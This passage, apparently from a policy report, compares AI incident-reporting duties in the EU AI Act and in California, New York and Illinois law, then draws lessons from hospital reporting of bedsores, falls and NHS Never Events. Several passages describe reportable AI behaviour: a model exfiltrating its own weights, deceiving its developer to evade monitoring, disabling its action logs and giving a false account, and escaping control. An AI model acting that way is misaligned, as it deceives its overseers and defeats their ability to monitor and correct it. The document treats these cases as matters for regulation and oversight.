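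Article 111 is a larger obstacle because it exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III starts to apply, unless their design changes significantly from that date onwards. A credit-scoring system launched in 2026 could stay outside Article 73's reporting duty for years if its design stays the same. The European Union's explanation of the amendment extends the exemption to new copies of the same model, so the company could keep selling it. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

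The most plausible reading is that Article 73 has been formally in force since 2 August 2026 but will not oblige most providers to report anything until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The deployer's duty to alert the provider, in Article 26, is also postponed. The drafting leaves some room to dispute this reading. Chapter III has no single start date, because its section on the bodies that assess AI systems has applied since August 2025, and a regulator could point out that lawmakers did not postpone Article 73 when they had the chance.

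### The separate EU duty for powerful models

A general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT is not a high-risk system in itself. Article 55 sets a separate reporting duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

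The provider of such a model must track and document serious incidents. It must also report relevant information about them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the National Law Review confirms that the Omnibus did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's power to fine these providers took effect a year later, on 2 August 2026.

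Article 55 covers AI models but uses the term "serious incident" without adapting it to them. The definition refers to an incident or malfunctioning of an AI *system*, which is the finished application built on a model. The exclusion for testing before release also applies to models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office, but that it may not require reports on future incidents.

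The Act does not put a number of days on "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025, does. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to send a first report within these limits:

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
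| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. The deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. After the first report, the company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

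act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* presents all of these deadlines as a single timetable. A provider of high-risk systems should not rely on it, because the five-day limit, the four-weekly updates and the 60-day final report are not in Article 73. The summary does mention a useful rule for repeated failures, which is that a company can group several similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest one.

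The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights, but theft is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49) of the Act. The Act's definition only covers incidents that lead to one of those harms, such as death or damage. It is therefore uncertain whether a company has to report a theft that has not yet caused any of them.

The Code is also voluntary. Signatories can cite it as evidence that they comply with Article 55. Companies that do not sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show by other means that they reported promptly. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give such codes general validity through formal legislation, on the grounds that their legal effect is limited.

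### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a frontier model or started to train one. They must report any critical safety incident, which means any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
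2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and must take place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

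The fourth kind of incident is the only one that can be reportable when nobody has been hurt and nothing has been damaged, but many summaries leave it out. For example, a model doing routine coding work might disable the software that records its actions and then give its developer a false account of what it did. The developer would have to report this if it showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

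The second and fourth kinds both depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
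- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that a person could find in much the same form without using an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

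The threshold for harm therefore varies widely within one definition. A single broken arm makes an event a critical safety incident if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control. If a criminal used a model through an ordinary account to help release a chemical agent, the incident would fall under the second kind, and the harm would presumably have to exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion. If a gang stole a model's weights but had not yet used them to hurt anyone, the theft would not be a critical safety incident.

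### California's deadlines and reports

The 15-day report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The 24-hour report, for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, goes to an appropriate authority such as the police. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of an incident. A developer that discovers the theft in the last example might have good reason to fear that people will die, but it does not yet have to report within 24 hours because nobody has been injured.

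The report can be short, but it must include the date, a plain description of the event, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Because internal use is covered, California's duty to report can begin before a model goes on sale, unlike most of the EU's duties. The public can report incidents to the same office, and developers can correct or add to their reports later.

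SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its civil penalties apply only to large ones, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including revenue from affiliated companies. The law also encourages developers to report similar incidents with models below the computing threshold.

### What New York changed

New York has had two definitions of a reportable incident. The first was in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. The second came with the amendment in March 2026.

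The text signed in December used the term "safety incident". One way to meet the definition was a known case of "critical harm", which had to reach the threshold of 100 casualties or $1 billion through certain weapons or through serious crimes that a model committed by itself. The other way did not require any harm. A developer also had to report four kinds of event if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

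- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request
- the theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model

The March amendment replaced this with a definition that largely follows California's. It lowered the casualty threshold for the catastrophic category from 100 to more than 50, and it made a single injury sufficient if the cause was stolen weights or a loss of control. It also dropped the general trigger for increased risk. Increased risk now counts only under the deception provision, which requires that the model mislead its developer and show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

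If a gang stole a model's weights but had not yet used them, the December text would have required the developer to report the theft if it was demonstrable evidence of increased risk, which would be hard to deny for a dangerous model. The March text requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. Similarly, if a developer's monitoring software failed for a week, with no harm and no deception by the model, the December text might have required a report, but the March text does not.

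New York kept a shorter deadline than California's. Developers have 72 hours, which run from when they determine that an incident occurred, according to Hochul's announcement of the signing. The December text was stricter here too, because its 72 hours could start as soon as the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

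### Illinois and the federal government

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) also uses the term "critical safety incident" and largely follows California's definition, so a developer that has classified an event under California law can mostly reuse that classification in Illinois. SB 315 adds a requirement for audits. Developers would still need to check the bill for the reporting deadline and recipient, which the shared definition does not cover.

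Federal law could override all three state definitions, but there is no sign that it has. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers must still comply unless Congress or a court intervenes. California's current deadlines also stand for now, because adopting the 48-hour limit that the governor's advisers proposed would require amending SB 53.

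California's Office of Emergency Services can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then meet its California duty by following the designated federal requirements.

| Duty | Who reports | What must have happened | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
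| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | One of the four harms, directly or indirectly | 2, 10 or 15 days at most | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Formally 2 August 2026; for most providers probably 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same four harms | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the voluntary Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
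| California, SB 53 (Illinois's SB 315 has largely the same definition) | Frontier developers | Death or injury from misused weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; or deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority such as the police for the 24-hour duty | 1 January 2026 |
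| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Frontier developers | Largely as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

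## Choosing between a listed event and a level of harm

Most of the triggers in the AI laws depend on how much harm an event caused, whereas nine of the National Quality Forum's events are reportable whatever the outcome. A severity threshold can cover failures that nobody predicted, but the organisation that has something to lose usually has to judge how bad the harm was. Researchers have studied this judgement closely in pressure injuries, where the recorded depth of a wound can determine whether a hospital has to report it and can affect what the hospital earns from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

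### Where the line falls for pressure injuries

A pressure injury, also called a bedsore or, in older studies, a "pressure ulcer", develops when a patient's weight presses on the same patch of skin for too long. Clinicians grade these wounds by depth. A stage 2 injury is a blister or a shallow opening in the skin. A stage 3 injury goes through the full thickness of the skin, and a stage 4 injury exposes bone, tendon or muscle.

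The Forum's list covers pressure injuries from stage 3 upwards if the patient acquired them after admission. A hospital can therefore keep a stage 3 injury out of its reports by recording it as stage 2, or by recording that the patient arrived with it. Staff can also misrecord injuries in good faith, since two nurses can disagree about the depth of the same wound and a busy admissions team can overlook a sore on a patient's heel. The list also covers "unstageable" injuries, whose depth staff cannot determine, so a hospital cannot avoid reporting an injury by declining to pick a stage.

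### Hospital records against bedside examinations

*Hospital report cards for hospital-acquired pressure ulcers* (Meddings, Reichert and colleagues, 2013) tested hospitals' own records against nurses' skin examinations, using adults discharged from 196 California hospitals in 2009. The records were billing data, which coders compile from the notes of doctors and wound-care teams. Trained teams of independent nurses periodically gave patients a full skin examination (Medical Xpress, 2013).

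In the billing data, an average of 0.15 percent of patients had acquired an injury of stage 2 or worse. In the bedside examinations, the figure was 2.0 percent, about thirteen times as high.

The two sources also differed on which hospitals were worst. Of the 49 hospitals in the bottom quarter by billing data, the bedside examinations rated only 17 below average, while 15 were average, 14 above average and 3 superior. A regulator relying on the billing data would have singled out as many better-than-average hospitals as worse-than-average ones.

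The study covers one state and one year, and its two sources counted slightly different things. Billing data cover everyone who left hospital, whereas the nurses could examine only patients who were there on the day, and long-stay patients are more likely to be there and to have bedsores. The study is strong evidence that hospitals' own records of these injuries are unreliable. It is weak evidence of gaming, because it does not show why the records were so incomplete, and coders cannot record a wound that no doctor described.

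### Coding after Medicare stopped paying

Evidence about hospitals' motives comes mainly from a change in payment. In October 2008, Medicare stopped paying extra for stage 3 and 4 pressure injuries that patients acquired in hospital, though it still paid extra if the patient had arrived with one. Coomer and McCall (2013), in *Examination of the Accuracy of Coding Hospital-Acquired Pressure Ulcer Stages*, put the average loss in 2011 at $6,456 for each case that moved to a lower-paying category. This payment rule gave hospitals the same reasons as a reporting duty would to record a lower stage or an earlier start.

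Coomer and McCall examined Medicare claims for patients who had acquired a pressure injury in hospital. In the 2009 financial year, 54 percent of these claims did not give the injury's stage, rising to 61 percent in 2010, so they could not trigger the payment cut. When the pressure injury was the main reason for the hospital stay, only 12 or 13 percent of claims lacked a stage.

Medicare's computers were probably responsible for much of this, although it looks like concealment. They read only the first eight secondary diagnoses on a claim, so a stage listed ninth was lost. In New York, counting from the first eight diagnoses gave 2.6 severe hospital-acquired injuries per 10,000 discharges, while counting from the full records gave 6.8. The pattern across hospitals doesn't suggest a simple profit motive either, since for-profit hospitals left out the stage least often, on 24 percent of claims.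 Academic medical centres left it out on 58 percent, perhaps because their patients tend to have more diagnoses, which would push the stage further down the claim.

Hospitals could also avoid the cut without breaking any rule, because official guidelines told coders to record a stage 3 injury as present on admission if the patient had arrived with a milder one that got worse in hospital. If a patient arrived with a blister and the hospital let it deepen into an open wound, the hospital could still record the wound as present on admission.

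Another study, *Evaluation of the Present-on-Admission Indicator among Hospitalized Fee-for-Service Medicare Patients*, compared hospitals' records for 2011 with the same patients' earlier medical bills. Among admissions with a pressure injury, hospitals recorded the injury as having begun in hospital in 5.2 percent, but in 49.7 percent the patient's earlier bills showed no sign of one. The true figure is probably between the two, because a person can develop a pressure injury at home without anyone billing for it. The exclusions in the official quality measure removed 91.2 percent of the admissions with a pressure injury from the calculation.

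*Quality Improvement Initiatives Need Rigorous Evaluation* (Averill, Hughes and colleagues, 2016) provides the strongest evidence against widespread reclassification. (Their affiliations include 3M Health Information Systems, a commercial vendor.) They reasoned that if hospitals were disguising severe injuries, fewer would appear in Medicare's claims, but the number hardly changed, from 21,993 in 2010 to 22,513 in 2014. They added that deliberate miscoding would be a false claim, with legal consequences.

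However, their figures start a year after the payment change, so they would miss any shift hospitals made immediately. The figures are better evidence about a later penalty, which cut Medicare payments by 1 percent for the quarter of hospitals with the worst complication rates. Medicare based the first round of that penalty on results from mid-2011 to the end of 2013, and recorded severe injuries did not drop over that period.

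The neighbouring categories did grow. Severe injuries that hospitals recorded as present on admission rose from 139,991 to 159,342, and hospital-acquired injuries with a low stage or no stage rose from 83,545 to 132,062. Disguised cases would end up in these categories, but the second increase is more than twice the number of severe injuries that hospitals reported in any of those years, so disguise is unlikely to account for most of that increase. Medicare also began accepting up to 25 diagnoses per claim in 2011, which alone could have raised the numbers.

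Billing data from Florida, New York and Washington suggest the opposite. The University of Michigan's *As bedsore prevention efforts lag, experts offer advice* describes a study by Smith, Meddings and colleagues in which the recorded rate of hospital-acquired bedsores fell by 40 percent between 2009 and 2014. Stages 1 and 2 accounted for 96 percent of the fall, while the rate for stages 3 and 4 stayed at 4 per 10,000 discharges. The researchers could not tell whether hospitals had prevented the milder bedsores or had stopped recording them once they no longer affected payment.

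Studies of other complications have the same difficulty. Infection Control Today quotes Michael Calderwood, who led a study of the payment policy, as saying the policy "mostly led to changes in coding practices". He left open whether hospitals were misusing the codes or had started to document patients' conditions on arrival more carefully. Claims Journal's *Study Finds Hospitals Skirt Penalties When Patients Get Sick* (2016) reports a warning from Bastani, Bayati and colleagues that hospitals with high reported rates may be more truthful. If so, larger penalties would fall on honest hospitals and give them a reason to underreport.

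Together, these studies show that a severity threshold produces poor data when the organisation at risk records the severity. They also suggest that some reclassification probably occurred, but they don't show how much of it was deliberate.

### How downgrading lowers the count

An example shows why regulators struggle to detect reclassification. Suppose a state's hospitals have 1,000 pressure injuries in each of two years, and the standard of care does not change. Each year, 700 are clearly below stage 3, 200 are clearly stage 3 or above, and 100 are borderline. In the first year, staff record 50 of the borderline injuries as stage 3. The state then introduces a fine for each reportable injury, and in the second year staff record only 10 of the borderline injuries as stage 3.

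| Hypothetical injuries | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below stage 3 | 700 | 700 |
| Borderline, recorded below stage 3 | 50 | 90 |
| Borderline, recorded as stage 3 | 50 | 10 |
| Clearly stage 3 or above | 200 | 200 |
| **Reportable** | **250** | **210** |

Reports fall by 16 percent although patients have the same wounds. A reasonable nurse could have made any one of the 40 changed decisions, so an inspector who reviewed them one at a time would find nothing wrong. The number of injuries below the threshold rises from 750 to 790, or about 5 percent, which could easily pass for normal variation. If the hospitals investigate only what they report, they also lose 40 chances to find out what went wrong.

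The same habits distort the figures more when the threshold is higher. If only stage 4 injuries were reportable, there might be 20 clear cases and 30 borderline ones. Recording a tenth of the borderline cases as reportable, instead of half, would cut the total from 35 to 23, about a third. AI laws are likely to produce even smaller numbers. If a developer has three reportable incidents in a year and one is borderline, a single decision could cut its total by a third.

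### Minnesota's annual counts

Minnesota uses both kinds of trigger in one reporting system. Its hospitals must report nearly 30 kinds of event. Falls count only if they cause enough harm, whereas an operation on the wrong part of the body counts regardless of harm. The table covers the years for which the reports and press coverage contain both the total number of events and the number of people seriously hurt. Each reporting period ended in early October.

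| Year | Reported events | Deaths and serious injuries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 340 | 110 | 32% |
| 2021 | 508 | 221 | 44% |
| 2023 | 610 | 238 | 39% |
| 2024 | 624 | 238 | 38% |

The 2016 figures come from Claims Journal (2017), and the 2021 figures come from the Minnesota Medical Association's *Patient Safety Suffered During COVID-19, MDH Report Finds*. FOX 9's *MDH says patient safety improving in Minnesota hospitals despite adverse health events* gives the 2023 total. CNHI, a newspaper group, reported the 238 deaths and serious injuries in 2024 and said the number was unchanged from the year before.

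A law that covered only death and serious injury would have missed 386 of the 624 events in 2024. Many of the missed events were probably pressure injuries, the largest category. The state's list makes these reportable based on the wound's stage, and hospitals evidently don't class all of them as serious injuries. Replacing the stage criterion with a general test of seriousness could therefore remove a large share of the reports.

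Pressure injuries and falls made up 64 percent of the events in 2022, according to the Minnesota Department of Health, and have accounted for much of the change from year to year. Pressure injuries accounted for most of the rise in 2022, while falls decreased slightly. In 2023 reported falls rose by more than 21 percent to 96, the department found. Officials and doctors have linked the higher totals to longer hospital stays. This is plausible, because patients who stay longer have more time to fall or develop a sore. But an increase in reported falls could also mean that the same number of falls caused more serious injuries, or that hospitals became more willing to classify an injury as serious. The counts don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

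The numbers for wrong operations are easier to interpret. The Minnesota Medical Association's *Adverse Health Events Increase Slightly in Latest MDH Numbers* suggests that these errors may have risen in 2024 because the number of operations grew by 8.5 percent, from 572,031 to 621,205. Anyone can test that explanation by comparing the number of errors per operation in each year. Neither number depends on a judgement about harm, although hospitals may still fail to report some errors.

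In 2025, reported events fell from 624 to 589 over a comparable twelve months, but more of them caused serious injury, according to the Minnesota Department of Health. A lawmaker who looked only at the total would have concluded that hospitals had become safer.

### Building a threshold from observable facts

Drafters who want a harm threshold can reduce the room for judgement by defining harm through facts that a medical record would show. The Joint Commission currently does this for falls. Under the criteria that the Joint Commission and National Quality Forum set out, a patient's fall is a sentinel event if it leads to any of the following:

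- a fracture of any kind
- surgery, a cast or traction
- a specialist consultation, treatment or comfort care for a neurological or internal injury
- a transfusion of blood products, for a patient whose blood does not clot properly
- death or permanent harm from the injuries

Suppose a patient falls, cracks a rib and recovers with painkillers. Under these criteria, the X-ray is enough to decide whether the fall counts. From January 2027, the Commission will use the Forum's entry for falls, which requires "patient harm". Painkillers are not a major intervention, which the Forum defines as a procedure involving significant risk, a general anaesthetic or a substantial invasion of the body. The reviewer will therefore have to decide whether the sore rib made the patient less able to do daily tasks such as getting out of bed. The Forum recommends measuring this with standard scales such as the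 Barthel Index. These would help if staff had scored the patient before and after the fall, but a fracture is simpler to establish.

Factual criteria have weaknesses too, because some of the facts depend on what the hospital does after the fall. Staff decide whether to order an X-ray or call a neurologist, and a hospital that avoids doing so will have fewer reportable falls. Avoiding an X-ray is easier when the patient has a cracked rib than when they have a broken hip.

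People also misapply detailed criteria when they have nothing to gain from doing so. Barahmani, Parriott and colleagues (2022), in *Findings from healthcare-associated infections data validation attestation in California general acute-care hospitals*, tested how hospitals applied the state's rules on reporting infections. They sent each hospital a survey with three invented cases, intended for the person mainly responsible for those reports. Of the 345 hospitals that replied, 49.6 percent got all three cases right, and another 31.9 percent got two. The cases involved no real patients or penalties, so most of the errors were presumably honest.

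The main advantage of factual criteria is that outsiders can check them. US nursing homes, for example, must record falls with "major injury", which their assessment form defines as a fracture, a dislocated joint, a head injury with altered consciousness, or bleeding around the brain. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* quotes the form's wording and examines nursing homes' failures to record such injuries. Some homes evidently don't report honestly despite the clear definition, but if a hospital has treated a resident's broken hip and the home's form shows no major injury, the discrepancy is obvious.

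A numerical threshold can work in the same way if the organisation already measures the quantity. The Joint Commission's current rule for radiotherapy covers a dose more than 25 percent above the planned dose. If the plan was 50 gray (the unit for a dose of radiation), a dose above 62.5 gray is reportable, and anyone with the records of the planned and delivered doses can check this. The hospital could try to change the plan afterwards, but a dated copy would expose the change.

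The rule applies only to doses above the plan, although a dose that is far too low may leave a tumour alive. The Forum's new entry instead covers a "wrong dose", which can include underdoses but does not specify how large the error has to be. Machines rarely deliver exactly the planned dose, so hospitals need some tolerance, and they may choose different tolerances if the entry does not set one. A percentage threshold that applied in both directions would cover underdoses and still be easy to check.

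### What lists miss, and how organisations can narrow them

A list covers only the failures that its drafters thought to include. In 2014 Minnesota added four categories, among them death or injury during a low-risk pregnancy and failure to communicate test results. Insurance Journal's *Errors Increase in Minnesota Hospitals but Deaths Decrease* (2015) reports 277 events and eight deaths under the old categories, and 308 events and 13 deaths with the new ones. The old list would have missed five of the 13 deaths, even though death in childbirth is not a new kind of harm. A rule that covered every preventable death would have included those five.

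Lists also change slowly. The Forum's previous edition dates from 2011. One of the five events added in the new edition is harm to patients whose condition worsens without staff noticing, though hospitals surely had such cases before. Under the voting procedure, an existing event stays unless enough experts agree to remove it. The entry on sexual abuse and assault stayed because the experts did not reach the required level of agreement for either keeping or dropping it.

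An organisation can also game a list by narrowing what counts as the named event. The Forum defines wrong-site surgery by comparing the operation with the patient's documented consent, and the hospital writes the consent form. If the form specifies only "lumbar disc surgery", a surgeon who removes the wrong disc has arguably followed it. The Forum's guidance gives surgery at the wrong level of the spine as an example of a wrong site, so a conscientious reviewer would still report the error, but a reviewer who wanted to avoid reporting it could cite the form.

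If a law made any unauthorised access to an outside server reportable, an AI developer could similarly write its models' permissions so broadly that almost no access would be unauthorised. An inspector could still read the consent form or the permissions and see that they are too vague, whereas a borderline judgement about the depth of a wound may leave nothing to inspect once the wound has healed.

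### "Serious harm", "bodily injury" and "$1 billion"

The EU's term "serious harm" is the closest of the three to the hospital tests. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* ties parts of it to observable facts, such as admission to hospital. Its examples of treatment to prevent serious harm include "additional unplanned medical treatment", which could cover quite minor care. Property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the loss should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. An investigator could check both conditions. But the draft adds that assessments of seriousness should generally consider the scale, scope and monetary value of the harm, so a provider could still argue that a harm was too small to count.

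The draft's examples of irreversible disruption to infrastructure include the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore. Suppose an AI system deletes the patient records of two hospitals. One has good backups and recovers everything in a day, while the other loses its records permanently. Only the second deletion would meet this test, although the AI failure was the same. Reporting would then depend on how well the victim had prepared, which is a poor measure of how dangerous the system is.

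Under the draft, a provider that cannot tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible should send an initial report anyway, which is sensible. A similar rule for every judgement of severity would remove much of the benefit of downgrading, because a borderline case would be reportable until the provider could show otherwise.

California's term "bodily injury" leaves much less room for downgrading because it has no minimum severity. A developer cannot avoid a report by describing a broken arm as minor. Disputes will probably be about whether the developer had lost control of the model and whether that caused the injury. But much of what can go wrong with a frontier model happens on computers, and the term does not cover an intrusion that affects thousands of machines without physically hurting anyone.

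A $1 billion damage threshold is harder to apply than a percentage of a radiation dose, because a hospital measures its doses, whereas a developer would have to estimate the damage. In a hypothetical cyberattack on 4,000 businesses, an average loss of $240,000 would bring the total to $960 million, below the threshold, while an average of $260,000 would bring it to $1.04 billion, above the threshold. The developer would have to make this estimate without access to the victims' accounts, and it would have an interest in a low figure. It would also have to decide whether losses such as lost sales or staff time spent on repairs count as property damage. The alternative threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is easier to apply to deaths, but for injuries the developer would face the hospital reviewer's problem of deciding which ones are "serious".

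For some AI events, a drafter can write a rule that doesn't require measuring harm. A law could require a report whenever a frontier model's weights leave the developer's control without authorisation. Server logs could show this on the day it happened, before anyone had used the weights to cause harm. New York's December 2025 text came close to such a rule, but it also included a test of increased risk.

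The law would still need a harm threshold, like the one in the sentinel event policy, for events that nobody has thought to list. That threshold could use facts that outsiders can verify, such as a death, a hospital admission or the number of organisations whose systems a model entered without permission. A developer could get that number wrong, but the affected organisations could check it against their own records.

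## Writing the causation, preventability and exclusion clauses

Even when an event causes enough harm to pass the threshold, an organisation may not have to report it. It can argue that nobody could have prevented the event, that something else caused the harm, or that an exclusion clause covers the case. Each argument depends on a few qualifying words in the definition. The NHS, for example, has spent years in dispute over the words "wholly preventable".

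### England's dispute over "wholly preventable"

The NHS lists an incident as a Never Event only if national safeguards should make it wholly preventable. The Care Quality Commission in 2018 and the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch in 2021 both questioned whether the safeguards were strong enough. NHS England then graded them on a five-level scale adapted from workplace safety, from strongest to weakest:

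1. Remove the hazard.
2. Replace it with something less dangerous.
3. Redesign the equipment or surroundings so that the mistake is hard to make.
4. Change how people work, for example with a checklist.
5. Give general advice, such as encouraging staff to take breaks.

NHS England accepts only the first three as strong enough to make an event wholly preventable, because the other two rely on people doing the right thing every time. Wrong-site surgery, wrong implants, objects left inside patients and transfusions of incompatible blood were not wholly preventable by this standard.

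Those events make up most of the total. NHS England's *Never Events framework consultation 2024* (2026) gives a provisional count of 403 Never Events in the year to March 2026, of which 337 were wrong-site surgery, retained objects or wrong implants. The other types that failed the test bring that number to about 390. That leaves only about a dozen incidents of a kind that the NHS now thinks its safeguards can wholly prevent.

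NHS England also concluded that listing an event does not make it rarer. Some events with strong safeguards declined, but those with weak safeguards stayed about as common as before. For example, staff sometimes connected patients who needed oxygen to a supply of ordinary air. These mix-ups fell from 50 in 2018/19 to 8 in 2022/23, after hospitals received national alerts to remove most of the devices that made them possible. In NHS England's *Evolving our approach to patient safety*, the NHS's director of patient safety attributed the drop to the strength of the barrier and "not solely" to the Never Event label.

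The evidence on trends is rough, because the NHS has often changed the list and the raw counts aren't adjusted for the number of operations it performs. But the annual total was the same in 2025/26 as in the year before, according to LBC's *Mistakes that should never happen harm hundreds of NHS patients* (2026). Jeremy Hunt, who was health secretary from 2012 to 2018, wrote in June 2026 that the total had "barely budged over a decade".

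### The 2024 consultation and what followed

In 2024 NHS England asked the public and the health service to choose between four options. NHS England's *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework* gives the results:

| Option | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the framework as it is | 70 | 8% |
| Abolish it | 152 | 18% |
| Keep only the events that have strong safeguards | 224 | 26% |
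| Write a new definition that does not require events to be wholly preventable | 418 | 48% |

The 864 respondents were not a representative sample, because they chose to take part and 62 percent of them described their organisation as part of the acute (mainly hospital) sector. Support for the shorter list may also be weaker than it looks. Of the 109 people who explained why they chose it, ten would accept it only if their own speciality's events stayed on the list, and NHS England's grading suggests that those events would have been removed.

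NHS England had designed the shorter list to meet the recommendations of the two inspecting bodies, but both had changed their minds. The Investigation Branch's successor, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, now wants to abolish the framework. It argues that even strong safeguards may not make an event wholly preventable. The Care Quality Commission prefers a new process, provided it removes the stigma that the name "Never Event" creates for staff. It noted that other safety-critical industries can largely automate their barriers and keep people as a last line of defence, whereas healthcare depends on people throughout.

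People who defended the existing framework mainly argued that the public could not hold hospitals to account without it. About half of the 70 people who wanted no change gave reasons, and most of these concerned accountability. Some focus group members also valued the list as a way to get money for equipment. Barker, Rees and colleagues (2026), in *Unlawfully denying patients general practice access should be considered a 'never event'*, still see the label as a way to force change, and want it to apply when GP practices refuse to register eligible patients.

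NHS England answers that hospitals also record these incidents through other systems. But some of those systems depend on how the hospital grades the harm. The Public Service Ombudsman's *Ombudsman launches investigation into duty of candour* (2026) describes an NHS trust that classed an incident in which a person could have died as "low harm", so that it did not have to tell the Care Quality Commission. The trust reported itself only after the Ombudsman intervened.

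The accountability argument supports having a public list, but not the preventability test. People can judge a hospital by how often it operates on the wrong part of the body without anyone claiming that each case was wholly preventable. The Patients Association and AvMA, a charity for people harmed by medical care, both favoured the new definition.

NHS England published the outcome on 16 September 2025 and chose the fourth option. According to NHS England's *Never Events framework*, a "discovery phase" would test alternatives and aim to finish within six months. In August 2026 NHS England was still describing only the discovery phase, and no replacement seems to have appeared since. Hospitals still report under the 2018 definition. The government has also proposed moving the Investigations Body's functions into the Care Quality Commission.

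One model in the consultation would cover "serious, largely preventable and harmful clinical events", much like the US list, with a cap of perhaps ten types and a review about every three years. The other would keep a small group of wholly preventable events and add a capped second tier. The caps matter because, as NHS England warned, many more types of incident could qualify once the definition no longer requires strong safeguards.

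### How a preventability test distorts reporting

A strict preventability test removes events from the count because their safeguards are weak. If NHS England had adopted the shorter list, the Never Event figures would have excluded about 97 percent of last year's incidents, including those showing that surgical checks still fail hundreds of times a year. Some events have already come off the list for related reasons. In January 2018 NHS Improvement suspended the entry for mistakenly putting a breathing tube into the gullet without noticing, pending "further clarification". More than eight years later, hospitals still do not have to report this potentially fatal error as a Never Event.

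If the definition covers only events that proper care would have prevented, a hospital that files a report also admits that its care was not good enough. Many respondents to the consultation associated the term "Never Event" with blame, although most Never Events cause no long-term harm.

The National Quality Forum's softer test, "largely preventable", applies to each of its nineteen harm events. Its answer on how to judge preventability tells reviewers to look for departures from accepted standards of care, but the next sentence counts an event if such standards "are associated with" it. Read literally, that covers almost everything a hospital does, since there are standards for nearly all of it. A hospital could therefore use the same answer to justify either reporting an event or not reporting it.

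An earlier English framework, which *Closing investigations* describes, had a better qualifier. It covered "unexpected or avoidable death", so a hospital that thought a death unavoidable still had to report it if nobody had expected it. Before any investigation, staff usually know whether they expected a patient to die, and the patient's notes give an outsider some way to check.

None of the AI laws makes reporting depend on whether the developer could have prevented the incident, and drafters should keep it that way. A developer that encounters a new kind of failure will rarely know at first whether a safeguard could have stopped it, and a "wholly preventable" requirement would exclude the failures for which nobody has yet built a reliable safeguard.

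### How strong a causal link to require

Reporting rules also need words that connect the event to the harm. In the list that the Joint Commission and National Quality Forum published, seventeen of the nineteen harm events use "associated with", as in harm "associated with a medication error". The entry for test results that staff failed to act on uses "resulting from", which is harder to satisfy. The sentinel event definition instead excludes harm that comes mainly from the natural course of the patient's illness.

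The EU AI Act covers incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly", and requires a report once the provider has established a causal link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. In its draft guidance, the European Commission treats an incident as the cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred in the same form without it. For uncertain cases, the Commission seems to equate "reasonably likely" with "more probable" than not, which is a much stricter standard.

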